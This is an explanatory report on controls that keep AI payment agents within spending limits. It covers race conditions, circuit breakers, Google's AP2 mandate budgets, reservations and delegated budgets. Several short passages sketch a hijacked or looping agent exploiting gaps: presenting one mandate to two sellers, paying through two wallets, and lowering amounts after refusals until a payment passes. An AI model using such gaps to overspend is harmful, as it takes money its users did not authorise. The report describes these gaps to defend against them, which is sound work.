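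The 30-out-of-30 result is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. Khan wrote the faulty program for the test and set the model to give nearly identical answers each time, so the 30 runs are closer to one observation than to 30. In further runs at other caps, the unprotected design overspent only when three calls cost more than the cap, so it would have stayed within a cap of 100. The experiment shows that the fault exists and that a lock fixes it. Nobody has yet measured whether companies that adopt these designs have fewer overruns.

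The same fault would do more damage with payments. Suppose an agent has paid $40,000 of its $50,000 daily limit, and five sub-agents each want to pay a supplier $9,500. They all read the counter at the same moment, find $10,000 left and pay. The total reaches $87,500. With a lock and a reservation, which a later section describes, only the first payment goes through.

A shared budget can also divide the work unfairly. Khan later connected the system to an existing Rust framework and let four sub-agents share a cap of $0.05. The sub-agents stayed within the cap, but the budget went to whichever asked first, and they completed 11, 6, 4 and 2 calls. In a company, one department's busy agent could use up the day's limit before another department's agent had paid an urgent bill.

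### Checks that come too late

Many existing controls track the wrong quantity or update their count only after the money is spent. Khan compared five of them with the Rust system on a task based on a real retry loop, with a cap of two cents. All five exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, while the Rust system never exceeded it.

Three of the five controls limited the number of steps, which is a poor measure of cost. In another test with a cap of $0.0054, a limit of five steps let one model spend almost 14 times the cap on average. The other two controls added up the cost, but only after each call returned. With the same model, they stopped at 168 percent of the cap because each allowed the call that crossed it.

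The Rust system got its perfect score with that model by refusing the first call and spending nothing, which makes the score less impressive. In a related run without a cap, the model finished on its own after spending 66 percent of the budget, so the system may have blocked work that the budget could have covered. At a higher cap, a locked Python counter and an earlier system called Agent Contracts also stayed within the limit. Both check the limit before the call, which seems to matter more than the programming language.

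Checking first requires estimating the cost, and Khan's default estimate reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, although the median was only 2.5. For a company with 1,000 sessions a day at $0.50 each, Khan calculates that this would tie up $3,000 a day in a prepaid account to cover $500 of spending. An estimate that adjusts to past calls brought the median down to 2.1. Asking the provider to count the tokens first made the reservation almost exact, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. With models that charge for hidden reasoning, Khan saw reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost.

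High reservations can cause a system to refuse work while money remains in the budget. In Khan's test of a single agent on the Rust framework, the system completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused 18, with about a fifth of the budget unspent. Completing all 40 would have exceeded the cap, so the system had to refuse some, but probably not all 18.

An invoice agent can largely avoid this problem. If a payment is for $1,800, the payment software can reserve exactly that amount before sending it. It needs a margin only when the final amount is uncertain, as with a payment in a foreign currency or a hotel deposit.

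A counter that checks first can still be wrong if its figures are false. Khan simulated providers that reported only part of what they charged. When a provider reported half, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over the cap. When it reported a fifth, all of them did, by an average of 138 percent. Comparing the counter with the true bill after every three calls reduced this to 593 sessions and an average of 23 percent. A company can likewise compare its payment counter with the bank's list of payments, and the more often it does so, the less an error can grow.

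### How a circuit breaker works

A spending limit blocks payments that would exceed it and lets smaller ones continue. A circuit breaker stops everything when it detects unusual behaviour. Software engineers first used it for programs that depend on another service. If the service fails, repeated requests waste time and can prevent it from recovering, so the breaker blocks them for a while. The usual design has three states, named after those of an electrical circuit, where current flows when the circuit is closed.

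| State | What happens to a new payment | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | It goes through, and the breaker updates its measurements | A measurement passes its trigger, and the breaker opens |
| Open | The breaker refuses it | A waiting period ends or a person intervenes, and the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | The breaker lets a few test payments through and refuses the rest | If the tests succeed, the breaker closes, and if they fail, it opens again |

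The breaker in freeCodeCamp's tutorial is simpler and has no half-open state. It allows an agent five turns and 15,000 tokens. If the agent exceeds either limit, the breaker ends the run and refers the matter to a person.

The tutorial is right that the breaker must check before every call to the model, but its code compares the limit only with the tokens already used. An agent that has used 14,900 tokens passes the check, and if the next call takes 4,000, it ends up at 18,900. Khan found the same weakness in controls that add up costs after each call. For payments, the breaker should add the new payment to the total before comparing the total with the trigger.

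Each new run in the tutorial also starts its counters at zero. If another program automatically restarts failed runs, the agent gets another 15,000 tokens each time, and the breaker never stops it for long. The breaker's state and totals therefore have to persist across restarts.

Sub-agents also need a shared circuit breaker. If four sub-agents each have their own breaker, which opens only when that sub-agent's payments would total more than $20,000, they can send eight payments of $9,500, or $76,000, before all four breakers open.

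### What should open the breaker

A breaker for a failing service usually monitors the share of requests that fail. This works badly for an agent that makes too many successful payments. In the example of 40 payments of $9,500, the bank accepts them all, so the error rate is zero while the company loses $380,000. Knight Capital's losses also came from surplus orders that traded successfully.

Ordinary monitoring can also miss runaway loops. According to *You can't debug what you can't see* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source software for running services, it checks whether a service is running, how fast it responds and whether it produces errors. The paper recommends also asking why an agent called the same tool repeatedly or why a task cost far more than usual. A circuit breaker needs measurements that can be used to answer those questions.

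| Trigger | Example for an invoice agent | What it misses | Honest activity it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical requests | The same payee, amount and invoice three times in an hour | Requests that the model has reworded | Repeated questions about a payment's status |
| Error rate | More than half of the last 20 requests fail | A loop of successful payments | All payments during a short bank outage |
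| Spending rate | More than $20,000 in ten minutes | A slow loop that pays once an hour | A large payment run at the end of the month |
| Repeated refusals | Other controls refuse five payments in an hour | A loop that stays within every limit | A batch of genuine invoices above the limit |

Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, gives code for the first trigger. The code hashes the tool's name and inputs and stops the agent the second time the same hash appears in a conversation. For tools that an agent has good reason to call repeatedly, such as one that checks whether a job has finished, he suggests stopping the agent at the third identical call instead. He reports the $47K loss second-hand, and the weekly costs he lists add up to little more than half of it, but the code can be judged separately.

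Like idempotency keys, the detector misses a repeated request if the model rewords it, so a company should compute the hash from its own record of the invoice. Anhaia also suggests giving a legitimate retry a different tool name so that the detector ignores it. That would be risky for a payment agent because a model in a loop could choose the retry tool and get another attempt, so the software should decide what counts as a retry.

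Repeated refusals are a useful trigger because they reveal an agent that keeps trying to get a blocked payment through. Suppose an agent requests a payment of $9,500 when only $2,500 of the daily limit is left. After the refusal, it might try $9,000, then $5,000, and finally $2,500, which goes through. The limit has worked as designed, but the supplier has received an amount that matches no invoice. A breaker that opens after the second refusal would stop the agent before it found an amount within the limit. It would also stop an agent that had two large invoices refused in a row, so the company might reserve such a strict trigger for repeated requests about the same invoice.

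### Automatic and manual resets

An automatic reset makes sense for an ordinary service, because a service that responds to test requests has recovered and can take traffic again. But if the breaker opened because an agent was paying too much, a successful test payment doesn't justify a reset. It shows only that the bank can accept a payment, which was never in doubt.

Suppose a breaker opens when payments within ten minutes would exceed $20,000, and a faulty agent sends payments of $9,500 as fast as it can. Two go through and the third opens the breaker. If the breaker resets automatically after 30 minutes, the test payment succeeds, the breaker closes, one more payment goes through, and the next one opens the breaker again. The agent therefore sends $19,000 every half hour.

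| Reset | Paid in eight hours | Paid if there is also a $50,000 daily limit |
|---|---|---|
| By a person, who finds the fault | $19,000 | $19,000 |
| Automatic, after a wait that doubles each time | $95,000 | $47,500 |
| Automatic, every 30 minutes | $304,000 | $47,500 |

A longer wait after each failure helps, but the agent still pays out five times as much as it does when a person has to reset the breaker. The daily limit has to stay in force whatever state the breaker is in.

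Manual resets delay legitimate payments when the breaker opens by mistake. If it opens at six on Friday evening and nobody looks at it until nine on Monday morning, the agent's payments are held for 63 hours. That hardly matters for an invoice due in 30 days, but wages due on Saturday would be late, so a company that lets an agent pay wages needs somebody on call at weekends.

The choice between an automatic and a manual reset can reasonably depend on what caused the stop. If the bank's system was down, the breaker can reset automatically once the bank responds again, provided the software first checks whether any payments went through during the outage. If the agent spent too fast, repeated itself or ignored refusals, a person should reset the breaker. If the cause is unclear, a manual reset is safer, because a late payment is usually easier to fix than a wrong one.

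The agent must not be able to reset its own breaker, either directly or by restarting itself. Whoever is waiting for the payment should not control the reset either, because they have a reason to approve it quickly. Someone in the finance department who did not set the agent's task would be a better choice.

The reviewer needs enough information to decide whether to close the breaker. freeCodeCamp's breaker shows which limit the agent exceeded and by how much, and the tutorial has the reviewer compare the run with a task description written before the run began. For an invoice agent, the reviewer should see recent payments next to the invoices they were meant to pay. Any requests still waiting should be visible too, because a backlog of faulty ones could go out as soon as the breaker closes. The reviewer can also use the half-open state to release one payment and check it against its invoice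 before allowing the rest.

Resetting the breaker should not clear the running totals. An agent that paid $19,000 before the breaker opened should have $31,000 of its $50,000 daily limit left after the reset. If the same breaker opens again an hour later, the first reviewer probably missed the cause, so a second person should investigate and use the kill switch if the fault is still unclear.

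## Budgets in Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules that lets an agent prove to shops and payment firms what its user has authorised. Google released the current version, v0.2, in April 2026, when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for work on replacing passwords. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still described v0.2 in late August. The user's mandate, or signed permission, can include a budget for several purchases. The budget is simple to calculate, but AP2 does not make any one firm responsible for the running total.

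### Open and closed mandates

Suppose a user wants an agent to buy two concert tickets for at most $1,000 as soon as they go on sale. The user won't be there to approve the purchase, so AP2 divides the permission into two steps. The user first signs an open mandate, which sets conditions such as the maximum price and the approved sellers. When the agent finds tickets for $840, it signs a closed mandate for that one payment and presents both mandates for checking. A user who is present can sign the closed mandate directly.

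Each purchase needs a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money. A code computed from the shop's signed order links the two. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work as follows when the user is absent.

| Participant | What it does |
|---|---|
| Trusted surface, a screen that runs on ordinary code | Shows the user the open mandates and obtains consent |
| Shopping agent | Drafts the mandates, finds the goods and signs the closed mandates |
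| Merchant | Checks the order against the conditions in the checkout mandate |
| Credential provider, such as a digital wallet | Checks the payment against the conditions in the payment mandate, then releases a payment token |
| Card network, if involved | Makes the same check on the payment mandate |
| Merchant's payment processor | Checks that the token belongs to this order |

All these checks must run in ordinary code. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model as a possible attacker. A hijacked agent might still choose bad seats, but a wallet that follows the rules will reject any single price above the signed maximum.

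### How a $1,000 budget adds up

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines two cumulative conditions, a budget and a recurrence rule, which a user can add to the limit on each payment. If B is the budget, a is the new payment and a₁ to aₙ are the amounts in earlier closed mandates, the payment passes if:

a + (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) ≤ B

After approving a payment, the verifier must add it to the total. Suppose a user gives an agent $1,000 to furnish an office from two approved shops. The checkout mandate names the shops but lists no items, because AP2 does not yet let an agent split one list of items across several orders.

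| Purchase | Amount | Total before | Total if approved | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer | $420 | $0 | $420 | Approved |
| Chair | $310 | $420 | $730 | Approved |
| Desk | $350 | $730 | $1,080 | Refused |
| Shelves | $270 | $730 | $1,000 | Approved |

The refused desk adds nothing to the total. The shelves use up the budget exactly, which the rule allows.

The recurrence rule sets how often the agent may use the mandate: on demand, daily, weekly, every two weeks, monthly, quarterly or annually. It can also set a maximum number of uses, which acts as a velocity cap over the mandate's lifetime. The office purchases require the "on demand" setting, because a monthly setting would make the agent wait a month between buying the printer and buying the chair.

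Programmers could count these uses differently. The rule refers to earlier presentations of a mandate, and the agent presented one for the desk even though the wallet refused it. If the maximum is three, a strict program would block the shelves as the fourth presentation, although the agent has bought only two things. The rule also requires the maximum to be at least equal to the "current occurrences", and a program that leaves the new payment out of that number would allow one payment too many. The EU's rule on contactless cards has the same ambiguity.

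### Who keeps the running total

Checking a budget under AP2 requires tracking the total spent under the mandate, but the protocol does not specify who should track it. The credential provider must check all the conditions, and so must the card network if it is involved. This works as long as every payment goes through the same firm.

A mandate can allow payment methods from different wallets, though. Suppose the agent pays for the printer and the chair through one wallet and tries to buy the desk through another. The second wallet has no record of the first $730, so it approves the desk. If the agent also buys the shelves, it has spent $1,350. Each wallet could approve up to $1,000 based on its own records, so the agent could spend up to $2,000 across the two.

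A wallet that detects gaps in its records can return AP2's "unresolved_constraint" error, which is for verifiers that cannot confirm that a payment meets the conditions. The shop or wallet can then ask the user to approve the purchase directly. This protects the budget, but the user set the budget to avoid approving each purchase.

Even if the wallets could read each other's records, two payments checked at the same moment could both pass, as happened with Khan's sub-agents. A developer who built a trial version of *ERC-8312*, a proposed standard for limiting agents' actions on the Ethereum blockchain, concludes that enforcing the total requires a reservation in one record that every payment has to update. Separate firms first have to agree on where to keep that record.

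EMVCo, which writes technical specifications for card payments, has drafted a proposal for a shared record of users' instructions. In its statement on the draft, EMVCo acknowledges that cumulative budgets may need information about the user's intent that persists across several firms. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* reports that the draft, released on 1 September 2026, would create "Intent Services" where firms could register, look up and manage these instructions. PYMNTS gives the example of an agent with $300 a month for groceries, whose fourth purchase exceeds the limit although the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong.

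The comment period ended on 30 September, and no firm has to adopt the proposal. To enforce a budget, such a service would have to reserve money as well as report the balance. It would also collect records of a user's purchases from several wallets in one place, whereas AP2 is designed to show each firm only the data it needs.

### Overlapping mandates

A hijacked agent could present the concert mandate to two ticket sellers at the same time and buy four tickets for a total of $1,680, with each payment below $1,000. The replay checks described earlier would not prevent this, because the agent signs a new closed mandate for each seller.

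AP2 forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again until it has a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. The firms that check mandates sign these receipts, and the language model must not be able to alter them. But AP2 only specifies that wallets, networks and processors "MAY" reject overlapping mandates, so they can comply without checking for them.

The agent's side must therefore prevent the overlap. AP2's security rules place this duty on the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, which is the language model. This makes little sense, since AP2 also treats the model as a possible attacker. It would be better for ordinary code to check each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's key, as AP2 suggests elsewhere.

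The agent's signing software is a good place to keep the budget. Every closed mandate under an open one needs the agent's signature, so this software handles the payments through both wallets and can add them up. It has to reserve each amount before it signs, and every copy of the software must share one total. A wallet cannot confirm that the software does any of this, so the wallet's own check is still useful.

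The ban on presenting a mandate twice also conflicts with the recurrence rule. Read literally, the ban would block the chair purchase in the office example, because the printer purchase succeeded and the agent never received a rejection. AP2 elsewhere tells the agent to narrow an open mandate after a successful payment, "often preventing future presentations entirely", which implies that some mandates can continue. A developer therefore has to decide that a success receipt also permits the next use of a recurring mandate. The agent can narrow only its own record, because the user has signed the original, so a wallet that keeps no total will still read a $1,000 budget in the original.

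### New mandates, failed payments and refunds

Each budget covers one mandate. If the agent spends its $1,000 and then asks the user to sign another mandate for $1,000, the spending count for the second starts at zero. The user may think of the second mandate as a correction to the first, but has now authorised $2,000 in total. AP2 recommends that mandates expire as soon as the task allows and that users have a way to manage the active ones. Neither measure adds the budgets together, so a company also needs a total spending limit for each agent and one for all its agents combined.

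Dakota, a payment provider whose published documentation does not mention using AP2, found this problem in its own mandates. Customers who wanted to change a limit had to cancel the mandate and create a new one, which "silently gave the agent a fresh budget". Dakota now lets customers amend the existing mandate, so an agent that has spent 9,000 of a 10,000 monthly limit has 11,000 left after the limit is raised to 20,000.

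AP2 adds a payment to the total when the verifier approves it. This works like a reservation and is safer than waiting for settlement, but AP2 has no rule for returning the money to the budget if a payment fails. Suppose the wallet approves the $420 printer and the shop's processor then declines the payment. After the agent buys the $310 chair, the total is $730, although the user has spent only $310. The wallet would then refuse the $350 desk, even though buying it would bring actual spending to only $660.

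The wallet could restore the $420 to the budget once it has a signed error receipt from the processor. A timeout is not enough, because the payment may still have succeeded. For a refund, the wallet should wait until the money arrives, or the agent could spend $310 that the shop never returns. Restoring the budget then is reasonable because a refund, unlike unrelated incoming money, reverses a particular purchase. The count of payments should not go down, though, or an agent stuck in a loop could buy and return the same chair indefinitely.

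### Monthly budgets

AP2's budget has no time window, fixed or rolling, so a user cannot write a single budget that allows $300 of groceries a month for a year. A budget of $3,600 with on-demand use would let the agent spend it all on the first day. A monthly frequency with a maximum of $300 per payment would prevent that, but the agent could shop only once a month.

The user could instead sign twelve mandates, each with a $300 budget and payment dates restricted to a different month. These would act as fixed windows, so the agent could still spend $600 within minutes by using one month's budget just before midnight on the last day and the next month's just after.

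This arrangement also depends on how the wallet checks dates. If a closed mandate leaves out its payment date, the payment is immediate. In that case FARIGATE, a service that verifies agents' mandates, checks the current date instead. It describes this as stricter than AP2's own software kit, which suggests that the kit skips the check when the date is missing. If a wallet also skipped it, an agent could use all twelve mandates in January and spend $3,600.

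"Monthly" needs a definition too. A payment on 15 March comes 28 days after one on 15 February, so a program that requires a gap of 30 days would refuse it. For this reason, Dakota resets its limits at calendar boundaries. It uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so if a customer one hour ahead of UTC makes a payment at 00:25 on 1 August, it counts towards July.

### The missing unit

AP2 does not state a unit for the budget, which has an example value of 1000.00, so misreading the unit could make the budget a hundred times too large or too small. AP2 defines payment amounts in the currency's smallest unit, so 27999 means $279.99. The maximum for a single payment should also be a whole number of cents, but the example in the June 2026 documentation shows 100.50. A longer example on the same page is clearly in cents, with a maximum of 20000 for a $199 purchase. The documentation from late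 August contains the same inconsistencies.

Suppose the user wants a budget of $1,000, but the software that writes the mandate and the wallet that checks it use different units.

| Number in the mandate | What the writer means | What the wallet assumes | Limit in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | Dollars | Cents | $10 |
| 100000 | Cents | Dollars | $100,000 |

The $10 limit would block all four office purchases, so the user would soon discover the mistake. The $100,000 limit would allow them all, and perhaps nobody would notice the mistake until the agent had overspent badly, much as Citigroup's trader did not notice that 58 million was in the wrong field.

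Two test payments against a new mandate would catch either mistake. The wallet should accept $10.01 and refuse $1,000.01. The test should use dollars or euros, because the yen has no smaller unit in use and both readings would give the same amount.

### Who enforces these budgets

The FIDO Alliance is now responsible for settling such questions. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* says the transfer is meant to keep AP2 independent of any one platform. One FIDO Alliance working group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how users delegate actions to agents. Another, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is writing specifications for payments. It will draw on AP2 and on Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. AP2's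 *Frequently Asked Questions* says the sample code and software kit will continue to develop alongside the specification.

There is little public evidence that anyone enforces AP2's budgets on real payments. FARIGATE checks v0.2 mandates for approved merchants, payment amounts and dates. It records the budget and the recurrence rule but does not enforce them, because checking them requires information about earlier payments. Enforcement is planned for later. FARIGATE's records show which conditions it enforced, which may help resolve a dispute but would not have stopped the $350 desk purchase. AP2's sample agents use simulated payment providers, so they are not evidence of enforcement on real payments either.

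Two other products are described as having working budgets, but neither is a clear case of AP2 v0.2 in use. goodmeta's *agent-verifier*, a small software project, places a hold on the budget when it checks a payment, then confirms or releases the hold. This would solve the problem of failed payments, but the project uses the mandate names "intent" and "cart" from AP2's first version, and its description doesn't show how many people use it.

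Dakota limits spending both per payee and across all the payees under a mandate. Customers can check the remaining budget before they schedule a payment. Otherwise they might not learn until the due date, days later, that the payment was over budget and had not gone through. AP2's payment receipt has no standard field for the remaining budget, so an agent that uses two wallets cannot tell from its receipts how much it has left. Until wallets and networks share a total, a company that relies on an AP2 budget should keep its own count and check it before the agent signs each payment.

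## Software that checks an agent's running total before it pays

An AP2 budget can fail because two wallets keep separate totals. A single shared total can also fail if several requests read it at the same moment, as happened with Khan's sub-agents. For example, an agent with $1,000 left in its budget could have two $800 requests approved if both read the total before either payment is recorded.

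| Time | Request A | Request B | Balance in the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Reads $1,000 and passes | | $1,000 |
| 1 ms | | Reads $1,000 and passes | $1,000 |
| 40 ms | Pays $800 | | $200 |
| 41 ms | | Pays $800 | −$600 |

Both checks were correct for the balance they read, but the agent has spent $1,600. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which step runs first. If request B had arrived 50 milliseconds later, the software would have read $200 and refused it. A company that tests its counter with one payment at a time will therefore never see the fault.

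The overspend grows with the number of requests. If R remains in the budget, and n requests of a each read that figure before any of them changes it, all of them pass as long as a is no more than R. The agent then exceeds its budget by:

na − R

Ten simultaneous requests for $800 would exceed the $1,000 by $7,000.

### Reserving the money first

The remedy is to reserve the money when the software approves a payment. The amount available is then:

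available = limit − settled payments − reservations

The software handles each payment in four steps.

1. It locks the record, works out the amount available and refuses the request if it is larger. Otherwise it adds a reservation for the amount and unlocks the record. No other request can read the total between the check and the reservation.
2. It sends the payment.
3. If the payment settles, it replaces the reservation with the final amount. A hotel bill of $760 against a reservation of $800 returns $40 to the budget.
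4. If the payment fails, or expires so that nobody can carry it out any more, it deletes the reservation.

In the example, request A reserves $800 and leaves $200, so the software refuses request B. The lock covers only the first step, which takes a few milliseconds, so other payments do not have to wait for the bank to process A. If A fails a minute later, the full $1,000 is available again and the software will have refused B unnecessarily, so it may be better to keep B in a queue than to refuse it.

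The software must also save the reservation permanently before it sends the payment. If it sends the payment first and crashes before saving, it restarts with no record of the $800. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TrustBound*, make saving before sending the first rule of their design for a payment service that takes requests from agents.

The amount reserved must cover the most the payment could cost. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a payment ledger that reserves the full limit on each payment instruction, such as a single-use virtual card. This works only if the card's issuer keeps all charges, including fees and retries, within that limit, because the ledger cannot stop a charge after the card has left the company.

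### Late settlement

Deleting a reservation too early brings the overspending back. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a coordinator has a budget for two payments and allots one each to workers A and B. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends its payment too, but the reply gets lost. After a timeout, the software assumes that A has failed and returns A's allotment to the budget. B uses it to make a second payment, and then A's original payment goes through. The workers have made three payments on a budget for two, although each of the software's calculations was reasonable given its records.

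Zhu and Wang's system therefore never releases money because time has passed. It gives every part of the budget a status, and the parts must always add up:

budget = available + in transfer + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off

When A's reply fails to arrive, its payment becomes "uncertain" and B cannot use that money. The status clears if the payment service confirms that the payment went through, or proves that it did not and no longer can. If neither happens, the company can write the amount off, and no agent can spend that part of the budget again. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system that controls agents' use of computing resources, follows a similar rule. It releases a reservation if it has proof that the operation never started, and charges the maximum if the outcome is unclear and it has no better measurement.

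The software can safely rely on an expiry date if the firm that makes the payment enforces it. If a card issuer will refuse every charge on a virtual card after Friday, the software can release the unused amount on Saturday, once it has counted any charges still being processed. A timeout in the company's own software doesn't guarantee that the issuer will refuse later charges.

When a company stops an agent, the kill switch should keep the money for each pending payment reserved against the agent's spending limit until the company has established what happened to that payment. In Nandi and colleagues' example, an agent at a travel business requests a $200 hotel payment and receives no reply, so the business pauses the agent. The pause prevents new requests but does not recall the payment, which may complete minutes later.

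Nandi and colleagues tested their service against a simulated payment provider in 864 sequences of events, with lost replies, restarts and requests that the service abandoned before sending. It resolved 768 and correctly left 96 open because it could not rule out a later payment. The researchers chose the sequences to cause trouble, so these results do not indicate how often real payments would stay open. In tests with several workers at once, the service recorded conflicting outcomes when the provider's replies arrived out of order, and the researchers had to make it read and record one reply at a time.

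Payments with unclear outcomes count against the limit until they are resolved. The invoice agent normally makes 12 payments a day, averaging about $1,670. If one payment a day takes three days to resolve, about $5,000 of the agent's $50,000 limit is unavailable at any time. The software should keep counting unresolved payments even after 24 hours. If it dropped them from the rolling window, the agent could spend the same money again before they were resolved.

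### Refunds

When a refund arrives, the software needs a rule for which day's total to reduce. Suppose an agent with a rolling 24-hour limit of $1,000 pays $800 on Monday, and the shop refunds it on Thursday. By then, Monday's payment no longer counts toward the limit. If the software subtracts the refund from Thursday's total, the agent can spend $1,800 that day.

The software should instead subtract the refund from the original payment. This leaves Thursday's daily total unchanged but makes $800 available again under a monthly limit, because Monday's payment still counts there. Each refund therefore needs a reference to the payment it reverses. If the reference is missing, a person can match the two, or the company can leave the budget unchanged.

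### When the counter is out of reach

A network fault or a crashed database may prevent the software from reading the agent's running total. The software can then let payments through unchecked, which removes the limit until the fault is fixed, or refuse them all, which keeps the limit but delays payments to suppliers.

Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can avoid this choice for a shared budget. When two offices have lost contact with each other and with the counter, and the budget has room for one more payment, the first office receives the same information whether or not the second has already paid. If each office may pay without contact, both might do so and break the limit, so at least one has to wait.

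Dividing part of the budget in advance avoids this problem. With $1,000 left, the counter could give each office $400 and keep $200. During a fault, each office can spend its own $400 and the total cannot exceed $1,000. But neither office can pay an $800 bill, even if the other spends nothing. The counter also can't take back an office's $400 while that office is out of contact, because the office may already have spent it. Brokers that divide a customer's credit limit among several exchanges accept a similar loss of flexibility.

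Most invoices can wait an hour, so a company could refuse payments while the counter is unavailable and allot a small amount in advance for urgent ones. Zhu and Wang tested their design with small mathematical models and with two programs that they made crash at awkward moments. When they added the timeout fault, the tests detected it. They did not connect the system to real payments, and their proofs assume that every payment passes through a gateway that applies the rules.

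### Eight checks in AESP

The design of *AESP*, the digital currency payment system introduced earlier, includes a reservation. A separate program that the agent cannot alter holds the signing keys and the budget, and puts each payment through eight checks in a fixed order. The right-hand column gives the settings the paper proposes for an experiment.

| Order | What the program checks | Proposed setting |
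|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size of the payment | At most 100 units |
| 2 | Time of day | 09:00 to 21:00 |
| 3 | Recipient | 10 approved addresses |
| 4 | Blockchain | 3 approved blockchains |
| 5 | Type of operation | 4 approved types |
| 6 | First payment under a policy | A person must review it |
| 7 | Balance left afterwards | At least 10 units |
| 8 | Total spending | 500 in any 24 hours, 2,000 in any 7 days and 5,000 in a calendar month |

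The budget check comes last, so the program never reserves money for a payment to an unapproved address. The program checks the budget and reserves the amount in all three windows as one step. Suppose the agent has used 450 of its 500 units and sends two requests for 40 each. The first raises the total to 490. The second would raise it to 530, so the program refers it to a person, who by default has 30 minutes to respond. If the person approves it, the program reserves that amount as well.

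Each of the three windows blocks some spending that the others would allow. The monthly limit resets on the first of the month, so on its own it would allow 10,000 units within minutes of midnight. The rolling weekly limit holds the agent to 2,000. The daily limit doesn't restrict how fast the agent spends within a day, so according to the paper, a hijacked agent could use up the remaining daily budget within seconds of 09:00.

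The program keeps a separate total for each currency and does not convert between them. An agent with a daily limit of 500 in each of two digital currencies pegged to the dollar can therefore spend 1,000 dollars a day. A company that wants one overall limit would have to add a conversion step and choose an exchange rate.

*AESP* has 208 software tests but no published experimental results. The planned experiment would send it 1,000 unauthorised and 500 legitimate requests. The target is to block at least 90 percent of the unauthorised requests automatically while blocking or referring no more than 5 percent of the legitimate ones. Until someone runs the experiment, the case for the design rests on its logic, which handles simultaneous requests correctly if a single program processes them all.

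### Whether APEX's limit holds

*APEX*, the system through which agents pay for access to online services, takes a simpler approach. It allows up to $10 per request and $100 a day. To check the daily limit, it adds the new amount to the total of settled payments, including those whose access tokens the agent has already used. It does not reserve part of the limit for a payment that has yet to settle.

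The paper claims that accepted payments can never exceed the budget, whatever the sequence of requests. Its proof assumes that the software checks the policy before it completes the settlement, but that order alone doesn't keep simultaneous payments within the budget. Suppose an agent with a $100 daily budget has spent $90, and two requests for $10 arrive together. Each check computes $90 + $10 = $100 and passes. Both payments then settle, and the total is $110. With 20 simultaneous $10 requests, it would be $290.

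*APEX* uses a database lock when it settles a payment, which helps stop the same payment from settling twice. But the paper describes the policy check as an earlier, separate step, so if two payments pass the check at the same time, the second would wait for the lock and then settle based on an outdated total. The proof needs a stronger assumption, that each check includes every payment the software has already accepted. The developers could satisfy it by taking the lock first, then adding up the day's payments and settling the new one before releasing the lock. They report no test with simultaneous requests.

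The experiments compared spending with and without the limits in six scenarios, each run twice. The spending figures are consistent with a single run of each scenario at $10 per request.

| Scenario | Requests per run | Spent without limits | Spent with limits | Refused for lack of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 20 | $200 | $100 | 10 |
| Overspending | 15 | $150 | $100 | 5 |
| Reused access tokens | 10 | $100 | $100 | 0 |
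| Forged access tokens | 10 | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| Tokens close to expiry | 5 | $50 | $50 | 0 |
| Repeated settlement requests | 5 | $50 | $50 | 0 |
| Total | 65 | $550 | $400 | 15 |

The 15 refused requests account for the whole saving of $150, or 27.3 percent. Two-thirds of the saving came from the normal scenario, in which the agent asked for $200 of data on a $100 budget. If the daily limit had been $200, the saving would have been zero. The percentage therefore depends on the limit the researchers chose and would not carry over to another company.

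The paper's abstract gives 52.8 percent as the success rate for legitimate requests, but that figure is the unweighted average of the rates in six scenarios (50, 66.7, 0, 0, 100 and 100 percent). The two zeros are for attacks with reused and forged tokens, which the system should reject. In the other four scenarios, 60 of 90 requests (67 percent) succeeded over the two runs, and the budget blocked the remaining 30.

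*APEX* also blocked all 20 attempts to reuse a token, both with spending limits on and with them off, so the single-use tokens were what stopped the attempts. These tokens would not prevent the overspend in the example above, because each of the two payments gets its own token.

### Handing part of a budget to another agent

An agent (the parent) often gives part of its work to a second agent (the child), which needs money to do it. If a parent with a $1,000 allowance tells a child that it may spend $400, and the parent's allowance stays the same, the two can spend $1,400 between them. The software has to subtract the $400 from the parent's allowance, leaving $600.

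Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, presents a programming library that divides budgets this way. An early version contained a revealing fault, because it accepted negative amounts. If a parent with $1,000 gave a child −$500, the subtraction became:

$1,000 − (−$500) = $1,500

The parent had raised its own limit by delegating work. Version 0.0.4 fixed this by requiring every amount to be finite and at least zero. An agent could trigger the fault without bad intent, since a model might enter a refund as a negative sum, so software that checks a total should also check the sign of each amount it adds or subtracts. The same version fixed a second fault, in which an agent kept running after its dollar budget ran out.

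*Concordat* counts an agent's tokens and tool calls, but the company's own application has to report dollar amounts to it. The library stops the agent only once the budget reaches zero, so the application still needs to check and reserve the amount of each payment beforehand. Otherwise, the agent could make an $800 payment with $300 left. Sikaroudi's experiments tested a different feature, which withheld an airline agent's booking tools until the customer said yes, so they are not evidence about budgets.

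When a child agent finishes its work, its unspent money should return to the parent agent that funded it. In *L3M* (2026), a system for agents that create other agents, a parent lends part of its computing budget to a child. The software refuses a loan larger than what the parent has left, and the loan returns when the parent retires the child. When the budget is money, the software can return only what the child has neither spent nor promised. If the child received $400 and has a $150 payment outstanding, the software should return at most $250 until that payment settles.

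Zhu and Wang warn that when two agents pass work to the same third agent, it may receive two references to one allowance. If both refer to the same $400, the third agent has only $400 to spend, but software that adds them would let it spend $800. Each allowance therefore needs its own identifier so that the software can recognise duplicates.

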